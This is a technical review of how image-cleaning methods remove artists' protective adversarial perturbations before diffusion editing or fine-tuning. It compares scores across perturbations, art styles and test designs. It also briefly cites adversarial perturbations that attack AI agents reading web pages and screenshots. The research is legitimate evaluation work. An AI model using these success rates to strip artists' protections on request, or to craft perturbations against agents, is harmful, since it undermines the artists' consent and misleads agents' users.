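JPEG and GrIDPure score similarly on AdvPaint pictures, but for opposite reasons. JPEG changes edits of clean images the least, but leaves about a third of the perturbation's effect. GrIDPure removes almost all of that effect, but on clean images it causes more than half as much error as AdvPaint does without cleaning. More cleaning might improve the results with JPEG but would probably worsen them with GrIDPure. The clean-image scores on Stable Diffusion 2.0 are all within 0.7 dB of the corresponding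 scores here and in the same order.

Zhao and colleagues describe EditorClean's 19.35 dB as close to "the clean-image baseline" of 19.58 dB. That baseline is the score of clean pictures put through EditorClean, so the comparison shows only that the adversarial change has little effect left after cleaning, not that a customer gets nearly the same edit as from an untouched picture. Clean pictures put through JPEG score 22.23 dB, so cleaned pictures can give edits much closer to the untouched ones than EditorClean's are.

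Subtracting one distance from another can also hide an effect that remains after cleaning. After GrIDPure, edits of clean and AdvPaint pictures both differ from the reference by about 38 grey levels. The two edits could be nearly identical, or they could differ from the reference in opposite directions and be as much as 76 levels apart. An operator should therefore also compare $\text{Edit}(S(x_{\text{adv}}))$ with $\text{Edit}(S(x))$ directly, which the benchmark doesn't do.

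Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, make a similar comparison for a model retrained to respond to protective perturbations. They edit clean and perturbed pictures with the retrained model, and separately measure how much its reconstructions of clean pictures differ from the original model's. They point out that this difference doesn't measure lost quality. One retrained autoencoder's reconstructions differed from the original autoencoder's (30.9 dB) but were slightly closer to the pictures themselves (27.7 dB, against 27.2 dB for the original).

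The table's clean-image figures also count harmless differences, such as a tree in another place. ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences between generated pictures, gives some idea of the real damage. Edits of untouched clean pictures scored 0.107 on average. The score was 0.104 after JPEG, 0.124 after IMPRESS and 0.063 after EditorClean, so those edits were about as attractive as before or slightly less so. VAE-Trans lowered the score to −0.038 and GrIDPure to −0.167. Edits of uncleaned AdvPaint pictures scored −0.213, so by this measure GrIDPure harmed edits of clean pictures nearly as much as the perturbation did.

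### Other perturbations and a smaller budget

AdvPaint is a favourable case for EditorClean. With the other perturbations at 16/255, EditorClean scored lower on perturbed pictures than on clean ones by 0.3 dB for DiffusionGuard, 0.4 dB for SDS, about 1 dB for AdvDM, 1.7 dB for Mist and 2.1 dB for PhotoGuard. GrIDPure's score never dropped by more than about 0.5 dB, but its edits were still worse overall because it reduces quality so much even on clean pictures.

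Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with half the budget. These are the PSNR scores for edits of perturbed pictures, in decibels:

| Perturbation | None, 16/255 | JPEG, 16/255 | EditorClean, 16/255 | None, 8/255 | JPEG, 8/255 | EditorClean, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 16.27 | 18.53 | 17.29 | 17.99 | 19.39 |
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 16.94 | 19.35 | 15.71 | 19.57 | 19.68 |
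| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 18.35 | 19.32 | 16.38 | 20.31 | 19.43 |
| Mist | 14.57 | 16.32 | 17.87 | 16.13 | 18.40 | 19.39 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 16.39 | 17.52 | 16.07 | 18.41 | 19.38 |
| SDS | 16.03 | 16.98 | 19.14 | 17.33 | 19.08 | 19.42 |

At 8/255, EditorClean scores close to 19.58 dB for every perturbation, which is its score on clean pictures. EditorClean itself introduces nearly all the remaining error, so weaker perturbations would barely improve its score. JPEG has more room to improve, up to about its clean-picture score of 22.23 dB. It already beats EditorClean on DiffusionGuard, by 20.31 to 19.43 dB, and also does better on LPIPS and FID. The two are almost level on AdvPaint.

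The smaller budget also makes heavy cleaning harder to justify. GrIDPure lowered the PSNR of edits from 17.29 to 16.77 dB for AdvDM and from 17.33 to 16.50 dB for SDS, so by this measure it would have been better not to clean those pictures. VAE-Trans scored slightly higher on pictures with five of the six perturbations than on clean ones, which is consistent with its being trained only on noisy pictures.

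Zhao and colleagues tested JPEG compression at only one quality setting, which they don't state. At a lower setting, JPEG might have done better or worse than EditorClean for the same loss in output quality on clean images.

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing sanitisers that reduce accuracy on clean inputs by the same amount. They placed sanitisers in front of an AI agent that picks a requested product from a shop page. JPEG at quality 60 and a four-step diffusion sanitiser each lowered the agent's accuracy on clean pages by 3 percentage points. On pages with perturbations of up to 64/255, designed to survive ordinary web processing, the agent was right 40% of the time after JPEG and 85% after the diffusion sanitiser. Those perturbations were much stronger than the ones in the editing benchmark, so the result may not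 hold for image editing, but the same method of comparison can be used there. An operator can run each sanitiser at several strengths, choose settings that damage clean pictures equally, and see which removes more of the perturbation.

### Choosing how strongly to clean

The strength of EditorClean's cleaning depends on how much noise it adds first. These are the PSNR scores of edits, in decibels, for the four levels that Zhao and colleagues tried at 16/255:

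| Perturbation | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.15 | Noise 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 17.55 | 18.53 | 18.43 | 18.23 |
| AdvPaint | 19.36 | 19.35 | 19.11 | 18.43 |
| DiffusionGuard | 19.55 | 19.32 | 18.87 | 18.59 |
| Mist | 16.83 | 17.87 | 18.30 | 18.23 |
| PhotoGuard | 16.79 | 17.52 | 18.31 | 18.19 |
| SDS | 19.48 | 19.14 | 18.74 | 18.49 |

They chose 0.10. At 0.15, the average over the six perturbations is almost the same, and the worst score rises from 17.52 dB to 18.30 dB. An operator who knew that every upload was perturbed, but not how, might therefore prefer 0.15.

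Most services receive many clean pictures, but the benchmark gives EditorClean's clean-image score only for 0.10. At 0.20, all six scores in the table lie within 0.4 dB of one another, so the type of perturbation no longer matters much and most of the error probably comes from EditorClean itself. If so, clean pictures would score about 18.5 dB at 0.20, a decibel lower than at 0.10. For a service with few perturbed uploads, the choice is probably between 0.05 and 0.10, and it should measure how much quality clean pictures lose at both.

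Lin and colleagues compared a method that estimates the right noise level for each picture with a fixed level that gave the same accuracy on clean pages. The agent was right on 75.0% of perturbed pages with the fixed level and on 56.7% with the estimated one. The estimator hardly raised the noise for perturbed photographs, because their smooth, broad perturbations resembled ordinary content. Finer perturbations might be easier to detect, but a per-picture estimate should at least beat a fixed level before an operator adopts it.

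The damage from cleaning can also be concentrated in a small part of the picture. When Lin and colleagues asked a model questions about text in photographs, cleaning only the areas with text lowered accuracy about as much as cleaning the whole picture. Resolution mattered even more, since shrinking the photographs to 256 by 256 pixels for cleaning lowered accuracy by 35.7 points, while cleaning them in tiles at full size lowered it by 4.0. A benchmark of mostly portraits can miss this damage, so an operator should include signs, labels and documents among the clean test pictures.

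Fine-tuning seems to tolerate stronger cleaning than editing does. Zhao and colleagues trained DreamBooth models on 19 subjects and measured the share of generated pictures that a classifier assigned to the right category. With unperturbed training pictures, the share was 59.2% before cleaning and 58.4% after cleaning with JPEG, 61.8% with GrIDPure and 61.3% with EditorClean. PhotoGuard perturbations at 8/255 reduced the share to 23.7%, and cleaning raised it to 42.9% with JPEG, 54.7% with GrIDPure and 61.3% with EditorClean. GrIDPure badly damages edits of unperturbed pictures, but it did not lower the share here. However, this measure sets a low standard, because a model could produce the right category while losing the details that make a particular subject recognisable.

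### Why the measures disagree

When Zhao and colleagues tested Step1X-Edit without masks, the quality measures conflicted for PhotoGuard. JPEG compression lowered the PSNR of edits from 20.13 to 16.85 dB, more than doubling the squared error, and slightly worsened LPIPS, from 0.336 to 0.347, but it improved FID from 117.9 to 84.6. For AdvDM and Mist, JPEG improved all three measures, although PSNR rose by less than 0.2 dB.

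FID compares the edits and references as groups, without matching each edit to its own reference. Shuffling the edits among the references would make PSNR fall sharply but leave FID unchanged. JPEG may therefore have removed artefacts that made the PhotoGuard edits look unnatural as a group, while moving many individual edits further from their references.

This is more likely without a mask, because Step1X-Edit can redraw the entire picture. *Mitigating Content Shift and Hallucination in GenAI Image Editing via Structural Refinement* (2026) describes how generative editors can change a picture's geometry, field of view and colours. *Elastic3D* (2025) shows that even a small shift lowers PSNR sharply. Testing this explanation would require aligning each edit with its reference and computing PSNR again.

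There are no Step1X-Edit scores for unperturbed images that were cleaned before editing, so nobody can calculate how much JPEG reduces the quality of their edits. The reduction is probably large, because edits scored between 16.85 and 18.00 dB after JPEG for all three perturbations, even though the PhotoGuard edits started more than 2 dB above the others.

Some disagreement between measures is unavoidable. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) proves that, beyond a certain limit, no restoration method can make its results both closer to the originals and more natural-looking. When fine detail is missing, averaging the possibilities keeps the pixel error low but looks blurred, while a sharp guess looks natural but may be wrong. ImageReward similarly gives attractive results higher scores. When Zhao and colleagues raised EditorClean's noise from 0.05 to 0.20 on DiffusionGuard pictures,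 the PSNR of edits fell by almost 1 dB while ImageReward rose from 0.085 to 0.106.

*M3-Score* (2026) shows how much FID depends on sample size. With the same generator and the same real medical images, FID fell from 169.5 to 67.3 as the sample grew twentyfold. Using the same number of images for every sanitiser helps but doesn't make the scores fully comparable, because the sample-size bias differs between models. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) gives an example in which the ranking of two models reverses as the sample grows. Kang and colleagues chose not to report FID for their 100 test pictures. The editing benchmark's 2,100 edits come from only 42 pictures, so small differences in FID deserve little weight.

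Cleaning methods need to be compared on the edits made from their cleaned pictures, because a cleaned picture that is closer to the original does not always give a better edit. On pictures protected with PhotoGuard, GrIDPure's results were closer to the clean originals than EditorClean's by LPIPS (0.254 against 0.297), but edits of EditorClean's results scored higher (17.52 dB against 16.11 dB).

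For an editing service, it makes sense to measure the kept and redrawn parts of an image separately. A new but convincing background may be harmless, while a changed face is a fault, and a whole-image score combines the two changes. *Agent Banana* (2026) objects to whole-image PSNR and LPIPS for this reason, and computes them on the background alone when the edit concerns the foreground.

Even in areas that should stay the same, pixel measures can exaggerate the changes people would notice. In *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026) changed how an editor uses the source picture. Outside the edited area, SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, fell from 0.939 to 0.899, while an AI judge's score for preservation fell only from 8.70 to 8.54 out of 10. An operator should therefore have people look at a sample of edits before rejecting a sanitiser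 over a small loss in PSNR.

### When most uploads are clean

The benchmark reports clean and perturbed pictures separately, but a service receives a mixture. If a share $p$ of uploads carries perturbations, the average cost per upload is

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}} + p\,c_{\text{perturbed}}$$

where each $c$ is the cost of an edit of that kind of picture with the chosen sanitiser. When $p$ is small, $c_{\text{clean}}$ decides almost everything.

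If squared error were the right measure of damage and every perturbed upload carried AdvPaint at 16/255, then by the figures above, no cleaning would be best until about 22% of uploads were perturbed, JPEG from there to about 37%, and EditorClean beyond that. Few services are likely to see shares that high. But squared error overstates the case against cleaning because it counts harmless differences as damage. It also makes a ruined AdvPaint edit only about seven times as bad as an edit of a clean picture saved as a JPEG, which a customer may not be able to tell from an edit of the untouched picture.

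A better cost is the number of edits that customers reject. The following example uses invented rates throughout. A service receives 10,000 uploads, and the table counts the rejections that perturbations or cleaning cause:

| Option | Clean edits rejected | Perturbed edits rejected | Rejections if 1% are perturbed | Rejections if 5% are perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0% | 60% | 60 | 300 |
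| Light cleaning | 0.1% | 40% | 50 | 210 |
| Strong cleaning | 1% | 10% | 109 | 145 |

With 100 perturbed uploads, strong cleaning saves 50 of their edits but spoils 99 edits of clean pictures, so not cleaning at all would be better. Light cleaning is slightly better than both options. With 500 perturbed uploads, strong cleaning is the best choice. At these invented rates, light cleaning is worthwhile once about 0.5% of uploads are perturbed, and strong cleaning is better than light cleaning above about 3%.

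A detector can reduce rejections by raising the share of perturbed pictures among those the service cleans. Suppose, again with invented rates, that it catches 90 of the 100 perturbed uploads and wrongly flags 10 clean ones. Strong cleaning of the flagged pictures leads to about 9 rejections, and the 10 missed pictures lead to 6 more. The total is about 15, compared with 50 for light cleaning of everything.

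Selective cleaning also saves computation. At the speeds Zhao and colleagues measured on an RTX 3090, cleaning 10,000 uploads a day would need about 7 such cards running continuously with EditorClean, 21 with GrIDPure and 83 with IMPRESS, which took 12 minutes per picture. A single card could clean the 100 flagged pictures with EditorClean in under two hours.

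## Testing across image styles

A content-agnostic sanitiser may clean some styles better than others, but many published tests can't show this because they cover only one kind of picture. Zheng and colleagues tested UDAP only on faces, and Lee and colleagues tested editing with SRL-VAE on 100 ImageNet pictures. EditorClean's main benchmark has 42 pictures, 32 of them portraits. The evidence on artwork comes from a few other studies.

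### Why one rule may not suit every style

Brushwork, canvas weave and film grain are small, irregular variations between neighbouring pixels, and so are most perturbations. A simple model shows the difficulty this causes. Suppose the picture's own fine detail has a standard deviation of $g$ grey levels and the perturbation has one of $d$, and that the two are random and unrelated. The linear cleaner with the smallest average squared error multiplies all fine variation by $k$ and leaves a typical error of $e$:

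$$k=\frac{g^2}{g^2+d^2}, \qquad e=\frac{g\,d}{\sqrt{g^2+d^2}}$$

For a perturbation of 16 levels, the results are:

| Picture's own fine detail | Share of fine variation to keep | Typical error left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels (flat colour) | 1.5% | 2.0 levels |
| 8 levels (moderate texture) | 20% | 7.2 levels |
| 16 levels (heavy brushwork) | 50% | 11.3 levels |

In flat colour, nearly all fine variation must come from the perturbation, so the cleaner can remove it. In heavy brushwork, even the best cleaner of this kind has to remove half the texture too. However, any leftover perturbation is easier to see in flat colour. A ripple of three levels may be noticeable in a cartoon sky but invisible in thick paint.

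In the model, a sanitiser that learned to keep 20% of fine variation because its training photographs had moderate texture would also keep only 20% of the brushwork in an unperturbed oil painting. Real sanitisers adjust better to each picture, but they still fill in uncertain detail with whatever was common in their training data. GrIDPure's diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, so it may turn hatching or printed dots into something closer to a photograph's smooth shading.

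### Faces compared with paintings

Zhao, Duan and colleagues, who developed GrIDPure, concluded that cleaning suits photographs and modern-style artworks better than oil paintings, because the texture of oil paint is usually intertwined with the perturbation. They made this remark when discussing limitations and gave no separate scores for oil paintings and modern art.

Their results do allow a comparison between faces from CelebA-HQ and paintings from WikiArt, an online art collection. They used six to ten paintings per artist, resized to 512 by 512 pixels, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each set. These are the FID scores of the generated pictures, with AdvDM perturbations at 8/255:

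| Training pictures | Faces | Paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 119.8 | 201.9 |
| Perturbed, not cleaned | 424.7 | 251.1 |
| Cleaned with JPEG | 129.8 | 210.5 |
| Cleaned with blur | 119.2 | 218.2 |
| Cleaned with DiffPure, 100 steps | 117.7 | 214.2 |
| Cleaned with GrIDPure | 121.4 | 203.4 |

The perturbation raised FID by about 305 for faces but only 49 for paintings. Blur and DiffPure both reversed the whole increase for faces, but for paintings blur reversed about two thirds of it and DiffPure three quarters. GrIDPure reversed nearly all of it for both, which suggests that its lighter passes preserve more of a painting's detail.

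The differences among paintings are only a few FID points and the sets of paintings were small, so some of these differences may be due to chance. There are also no scores for unperturbed paintings that went through a sanitiser, so the shortfall after blurring could come from surviving perturbation or from lost brushwork.

The automatic quality score doesn't compare generated pictures with the artist's work, so a model that has lost the artist's texture can still score well. Models trained on paintings cleaned with GrIDPure scored 0.876, while models trained on the untouched originals scored 0.834.

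### Ten artists, judged by people

Hönig and colleagues relied on human judgement because they considered automatic measures of style imitation unreliable. They picked ten artists with varied styles. Five were contemporary, from the portfolio site ArtStation, and five were historical: Albrecht Dürer, Alphonse Mucha, Anna Ostroumova-Lebedeva, Edvard Munch and Edward Hopper. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures and generated images from ten prompts, such as "a piano" and "a village in a thunderstorm".

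The researchers compared each model with one trained on the same artist's original pictures. Five paid online raters saw images from the two models side by side, along with samples of the artist's work. They chose which image had higher quality and which fitted the artist's style better. The success rate is the share of votes for the model trained on perturbed or cleaned pictures, so 50% means that raters had no overall preference. Answers in a pilot study were barely better than chance, so the researchers added a training session and excluded raters who got more than a fifth of the control questions wrong.

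The table shows the published rates averaged over both questions and three perturbations: Anti-DreamBooth and Mist at 8/255, and Glaze at its highest setting. A1 to A5 are the contemporary artists.

| Artist | No cleaning | DiffPure with captions | Noisy upscaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| A2 | 16% | 35% | 50% |
| A3 | 10% | 28% | 40% |
| A4 | 27% | 43% | 56% |
| A5 | 11% | 27% | 49% |
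| Dürer | 14% | 32% | 40% |
| Mucha | 38% | 49% | 53% |
| Ostroumova-Lebedeva | 32% | 43% | 37% |
| Munch | 16% | 38% | 41% |
| Hopper | 24% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 19% | 33% | 43% |

With noisy upscaling, the success rate was about 50% or higher for four artists but only 23% for A1. For A1's pictures with Glaze or Mist, the success rate on the quality question was 12%. The best method also varied by artist. For Ostroumova-Lebedeva, noisy upscaling did worse than DiffPure and worse than adding random noise, which scored 42%. DiffPure was not content-agnostic in these tests, because each picture's caption guided the cleaning.

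An artist's fame made little difference to noisy upscaling, which averaged 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones, whose styles the base model had probably seen much less. Shan and colleagues had criticised IMPRESS for working poorly on lesser-known artists, but this result suggests that not every sanitiser has this problem.

Hönig and colleagues found that cleaning was least successful for artists such as A1, whom the model imitated badly even from untouched pictures. In many of the comparisons that noisy upscaling lost unanimously, they saw two similar images that didn't match the artist's style. That can't fully explain A1's score, because raters who saw no difference should have split their votes about evenly, but A1's raters preferred the model trained on untouched pictures more than three times out of four.

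The sanitiser may have damaged A1's pictures, or some of the perturbation may have survived. Telling these apart would have required a model trained on A1's unperturbed pictures after noisy upscaling. In a smaller check, raters compared original artworks directly with upscaled copies, and preferred the copies 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. But this check covered only two artworks from each of six artists, so the average could look fine even if one artist's work was seriously damaged.

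The researchers calculated a "best-of-4" score by taking the most successful method for each generated image. It exceeded 50% for every perturbation, which they took as a sign that different methods suit different styles. But the score is weak evidence for this, because the best of four attempts would beat a single attempt even if all four methods were equally good.

Few artists took part as raters. Most of those Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in the protection tools. The online raters may represent ordinary buyers well enough, but they could easily miss a change in brushwork that a painter would notice.

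### Three artists, judged by a classifier

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues used textual inversion to imitate three artists, with perturbations at 8/255. They generated 100 pictures per artist and had CLIP, a model that matches images with text, predict each picture's art genre. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three artists:

| Perturbation | No cleaning | JPEG | GrIDPure | EditorClean |
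|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.987 |
| AdvDM | 0.090 | 0.660 | 0.937 | 0.997 |
| Mist | 0.007 | 0.903 | 0.910 | 0.993 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.123 | 0.923 | 0.883 | 0.977 |
| SDS | 0.167 | 0.647 | 0.767 | 0.997 |

EditorClean's average scores across the three artists were between 0.977 and 0.997 on perturbed pictures. Its lowest score means 7 errors in 300 pictures, so even if all seven involved the same artist, that artist's score would be 0.93. JPEG's score of 0.660 for AdvDM means 102 errors, so JPEG could have failed completely for one artist and worked almost perfectly for the other two.

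Genre is a coarse measure of style because a poor imitation can still belong to the right genre, as Shan and colleagues noted in their reply to IMPRESS. GrIDPure appears to have done more damage than the genre scores show. Cleaning unperturbed training artworks with GrIDPure raised the FID of the generated pictures from 300.5 to 392.8, while cleaning them with EditorClean raised it only to 306.9.

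GrIDPure did much less damage in the same group's DreamBooth test, where cleaning photographs of 19 subjects raised FID from 135.7 to 140.5. This fits the idea that GrIDPure suits photographs better than paintings. But the two tests used different fine-tuning methods, and textual inversion may be more sensitive to small changes in the training pictures. Running both methods on both kinds of picture would separate the two explanations.

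### Differences between single artworks

*How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of artworks, examines from the artist's perspective which pictures a perturbation protects. The researchers used 200 paintings from WikiArt and 50 images each from StyleBench and OmniStyle, two collections made for style-transfer research. The pictures range from historical paintings to modern digital art. The researchers perturbed each one with six methods at nine budgets, from 2/255 to 18/255, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one artwork at a time.

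They then measured how similar the generated images were to the artwork. If $S_o$ is the similarity after training on the original, $S_p$ the similarity after training on the perturbed copy, and $S_b$ the similarity without any fine-tuning, the protection score is

$$h=\frac{S_o-S_p}{S_o-S_b}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. At 0, the perturbation had no effect. At 1, the model imitated the artwork no better than it had before training. The study used two measures of style similarity, CSD and ArtSim, and calculated a related score from CLIP-IQA, a measure of image quality.

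The same perturbation method at the same budget had very different effects on different artworks. The spread in scores between artworks was 1.6 to 1.9 times the spread between repeated runs with new random seeds, and the spread between artworks was the larger of the two for every combination of method, budget and measure. Comparing artworks whose perturbations were equally visible reduced the spread by only 10% to 19%. Two artworks with similar texture and equally visible perturbations scored 0.95 and 0.02. Artworks that resisted one method also tended to resist the others.

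These differences existed before any cleaning, which matters for testing because any sanitiser will seem to work well on a style that perturbations barely affect. The average CSD score was 0.478 for OmniStyle pictures and 0.567 for WikiArt paintings. Kang and colleagues suspect that flat designs and modern digital art, which are more common in OmniStyle, explain part of the gap.

For 100 of the artworks, the researchers also cleaned the perturbed copies before fine-tuning, using either JPEG compression at quality 75 or noisy upscaling. They counted an artwork as still protected if its score reached a threshold set by human raters. At that threshold, about half of the generated images had lost the style or were too distorted to use. After noisy upscaling, the most effective perturbation method at 18/255 still protected 54% of artworks by CSD, 47% by ArtSim and 55% by CLIP-IQA.

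Whether an artwork stays protected after cleaning depends on the picture as well as on chance. A program had flagged the artworks for which it predicted that no perturbation would remain effective after noisy upscaling. Measured by CSD, 33% of the flagged artworks were still protected, compared with 74% of the others.

These results look less favourable to noisy upscaling than those of Hönig and colleagues, but Kang and colleagues used a budget more than twice as large, trained each model on one picture instead of 18, and used automatic measures instead of human raters. Their score also counts damage from the sanitiser as protection. Suppose $S_o$ is 0.80, $S_b$ is 0.30, and training on the cleaned, perturbed copy gives a similarity of 0.55. The score is then $0.25/0.50=0.5$, above the CSD threshold of 0.40. If training on a cleaned copy of the *unperturbed* artwork gave 0.60, then 0.4 of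 that score would come from damage by the sanitiser and only 0.1 from the perturbation. Kang and colleagues describe no such control, so some artworks may count as protected only because upscaling damaged them.

The study also doesn't break down its post-cleaning results by collection or texture. It shows that individual artworks respond differently to noisy upscaling, but not which styles respond badly.

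### Does texture make a picture harder to clean?

Martin and colleagues state that heavily textured or noisy artworks hide perturbations well, while flat-shaded ones are easier to clean. They call this a notable finding, but they mention it only in their background section and cite no study. The passage is about noisy upscaling and appears to describe the work of Hönig and colleagues, who reported results by artist and did not measure texture. The claim is plausible, and the simple model above predicts it, but no published measurement seems to support it.

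Kang and colleagues measured texture, but only studied how it related to the effect of perturbations before cleaning. They split each artwork into patches, compressed the patches as JPEGs, and used file size as a measure of complexity, since fine detail takes more data to store. The average protection score was lower for the most complex quarter of the artworks than for the simplest quarter, by 0.17 with CSD, 0.20 with ArtSim and 0.10 with CLIP-IQA. Perturbations therefore do less harm to textured works. Without a comparison to uncleaned copies, researchers could wrongly conclude that textured works are easier to clean, when there was less damage to undo.

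Other evidence is mixed. In the examples that Shan and colleagues published, IMPRESS worked less well on smooth-surfaced styles than on others, but it also removed texture from unperturbed art. Hönig and colleagues later tested the work of one contemporary cartoon-style artist, and they too give only example pictures. Noisy upscaling allowed almost perfect imitation, even though the makers of Glaze had just improved its protection of smooth art such as anime and cartoons.

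Part of the disagreement may be about what "hard to clean" means. A smooth picture may be hard to clean because any remaining pattern is visible, and a textured one because removing the pattern also removes brushwork. Reporting the adversarial effect that remains after cleaning separately from the damage cleaning does to clean images could show that both statements are true.

### What an adequate test would include

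An operator should divide the test pictures into named style groups before seeing any results. For a general editing service, the groups might be:

- ordinary photographs
- grainy or low-light photographs
- oil paintings with visible brushwork
- smooth paintings
- watercolours
- pencil and ink drawings
- prints and comics with hatching or dots
- flat illustrations and anime
- three-dimensional renders
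- screenshots and documents

Each group needs work by many artists, because otherwise a result for "watercolours" may only be a result for one painter. The pictures should also be the size that customers upload, since shrinking a large painting to 512 by 512 pixels averages away much of its brushwork before the test begins.

Every picture should go through the editor in four versions: untouched, cleaned, perturbed, and perturbed then cleaned. The untouched version shows whether the editor can handle the style at all, and the perturbed one shows whether there is any damage to repair. The cleaned version shows how much cleaning degrades an unperturbed picture in that style. The sanitiser should run at one fixed setting throughout, since a service that ignores style can't adjust it for each style.

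The report should state how much of the adversarial effect remains in each group and how much the sanitiser degrades that group's clean images. It should also identify the worst group, because failures concentrated in one group may barely change the overall average. With ten groups of 30 pictures, 6 failures give an average failure rate of 2%, but if all 6 are ink drawings, the sanitiser fails on 20% of ink drawings.

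Thirty pictures per group is also fewer than it sounds. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ pictures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 30 pictures, this is about 10%. The table gives the same 95% upper limit for other results:

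| Pictures in the group | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |

Each limit applies to only one group. To claim with 95% confidence that all ten groups have failure rates below 10%, an operator would need to test about 51 pictures per group and find no failures.

Chance can also make one group look bad. If the true failure rate were 5% in all ten groups of 30 pictures, there would still be a 47% chance that at least one group had four or more failures. The operator should retest the worst group with new pictures before concluding that the sanitiser can't handle that style.

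Testing more pictures makes the average score more precise than repeating runs on the same ones. At a fixed budget, Kang and colleagues found that CSD scores had a standard deviation of 0.230 between artworks and 0.121 between seeds. If scores after cleaning vary similarly, the average for 30 pictures has a standard error of about 0.042. Running each picture with three seeds lowers it to about 0.038, while running 90 pictures with one seed each lowers it to 0.024.

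If one style still fails after a retest, the operator can use a lighter setting for every image and accept that more perturbations will survive. The service could instead recognise that style and skip or change the cleaning, but the system would then no longer be content-agnostic, and the operator would also have to test for errors in recognising the style.

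## Testing against perturbations built to survive cleaning

A sanitiser that does well on every style of picture can still fail against an adaptive perturbation, which is one computed to survive that sanitiser. Researchers computed most of the perturbations in the tests so far against a generator alone. Those tests therefore measure how well a sanitiser handles pictures altered with existing tools, but not how well it would handle adaptive perturbations.

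Lin and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a model that reads screenshots. Saving the screenshots as JPEGs at quality 75 cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but the rate rose to 53.3% when the attackers accounted for JPEG compression when designing the attack.

### Who moves last

An artist publishes a perturbed picture once and can't withdraw the copies. Anyone who wants to clean it can choose a method years later, after studying the perturbation. *BlurGuard* points out that this reverses the usual order in security research, where attackers adapt to a known defence. To be safe, a protective perturbation has to survive every cleaning method anyone might use, including those nobody has invented yet.

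Someone attacking a live service, by contrast, acts after the operator has committed to a sanitiser, and can upload a picture, look at the result, change the picture and try again. One success may be enough if the aim is to make the editor produce something harmful. If a sanitiser adds random noise and fails on 5% of attempts, twenty uploads give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one failure. The same 5% failure rate gives an artist almost no protection, because whoever cleans the picture can also try again.

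Makers of protection tools can't change pictures that are already published, but they can release a new version for future ones, as the Glaze team did after noisy upscaling appeared. An operator's test results can therefore become outdated even if nobody attacks the service directly.

### Perturbations that survive JPEG compression

JPEG compression removes perturbations that are small compared with its rounding steps. *DCT-Shield* (2025) avoids this by computing the perturbation on the rounded whole numbers that a JPEG file stores, so each change is about as large as a rounding step.

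Suppose the original coefficient is 0 and the step is 10, so a one-unit change raises it to 10. Compressing the picture again with a step of 6 rounds 10/6 to 2 and returns 12, so the change survives. A step of 30 would round 10/30 to 0 and erase it. A perturbation designed for one quality setting therefore mostly survives compression at higher settings, which use smaller steps, but may not survive at much lower ones.

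The researchers tested 150 pictures with InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions. After JPEG compression at qualities from 65 to 95, DCT-Shield still disrupted edits more than PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist and SDS did. It also did better overall after cropping and resizing, and after AdvClean, a cleaner based on image filters. None of these three operations uses a diffusion model, so the results are little evidence of how well DCT-Shield would survive DiffPure or GrIDPure, which do.

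Lowering the JPEG quality is not a lasting solution, because the designer of the perturbation can also target lower qualities, though this makes the perturbation more visible. The designer doesn't need to know the exact setting. Lin and colleagues asked a model questions about 126 photographs containing text, with perturbations of 8/255. After JPEG compression at quality 20, accuracy was 66.9% against a set of perturbations designed for qualities down to 60. Accuracy fell to 57.1% when they added a perturbation designed for qualities down to 10.

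### Coarse perturbations and the best of seven sanitisers

In ordinary pictures, broad variations in brightness carry far more energy than fine ones. Most perturbations add too much fine variation, which makes them easier to remove. BlurGuard blurs the perturbation, but not the picture, by a different amount in each region, so the balance between broad and fine variation stays close to that of the original.

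To test it, the *BlurGuard* researchers perturbed 80 photographs at 16/255 and cleaned each one with seven methods: JPEG, JPEG followed by upscaling, noisy upscaling, IMPRESS, DiffPure, GrIDPure and PDM-Pure. They then edited the results with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept the score of the most successful method. This is the worst case for the person protecting the picture. Higher FID here means that edits remained further from those of clean pictures:

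| Perturbation | FID without cleaning | FID after the most successful method | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| SDS | 189 | 91 | 48% |
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |

BlurGuard kept 93% of its effect after cleaning, but it was by far the weakest of the five before cleaning. After cleaning, its FID was only about 10% above AdvDM's. At 8/255 the two FIDs were almost equal, at 84.4 and 83.3.

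The researchers describe the evaluation as choosing the best cleaning method for each picture. That works for LPIPS, where BlurGuard scored 0.32 and the others 0.26 to 0.30. FID can't be calculated for a single picture, and the FID figures in the table match the single cleaning method that gave the lowest FID over the whole set. That method was JPEG for BlurGuard and DiffPure for three of the others.

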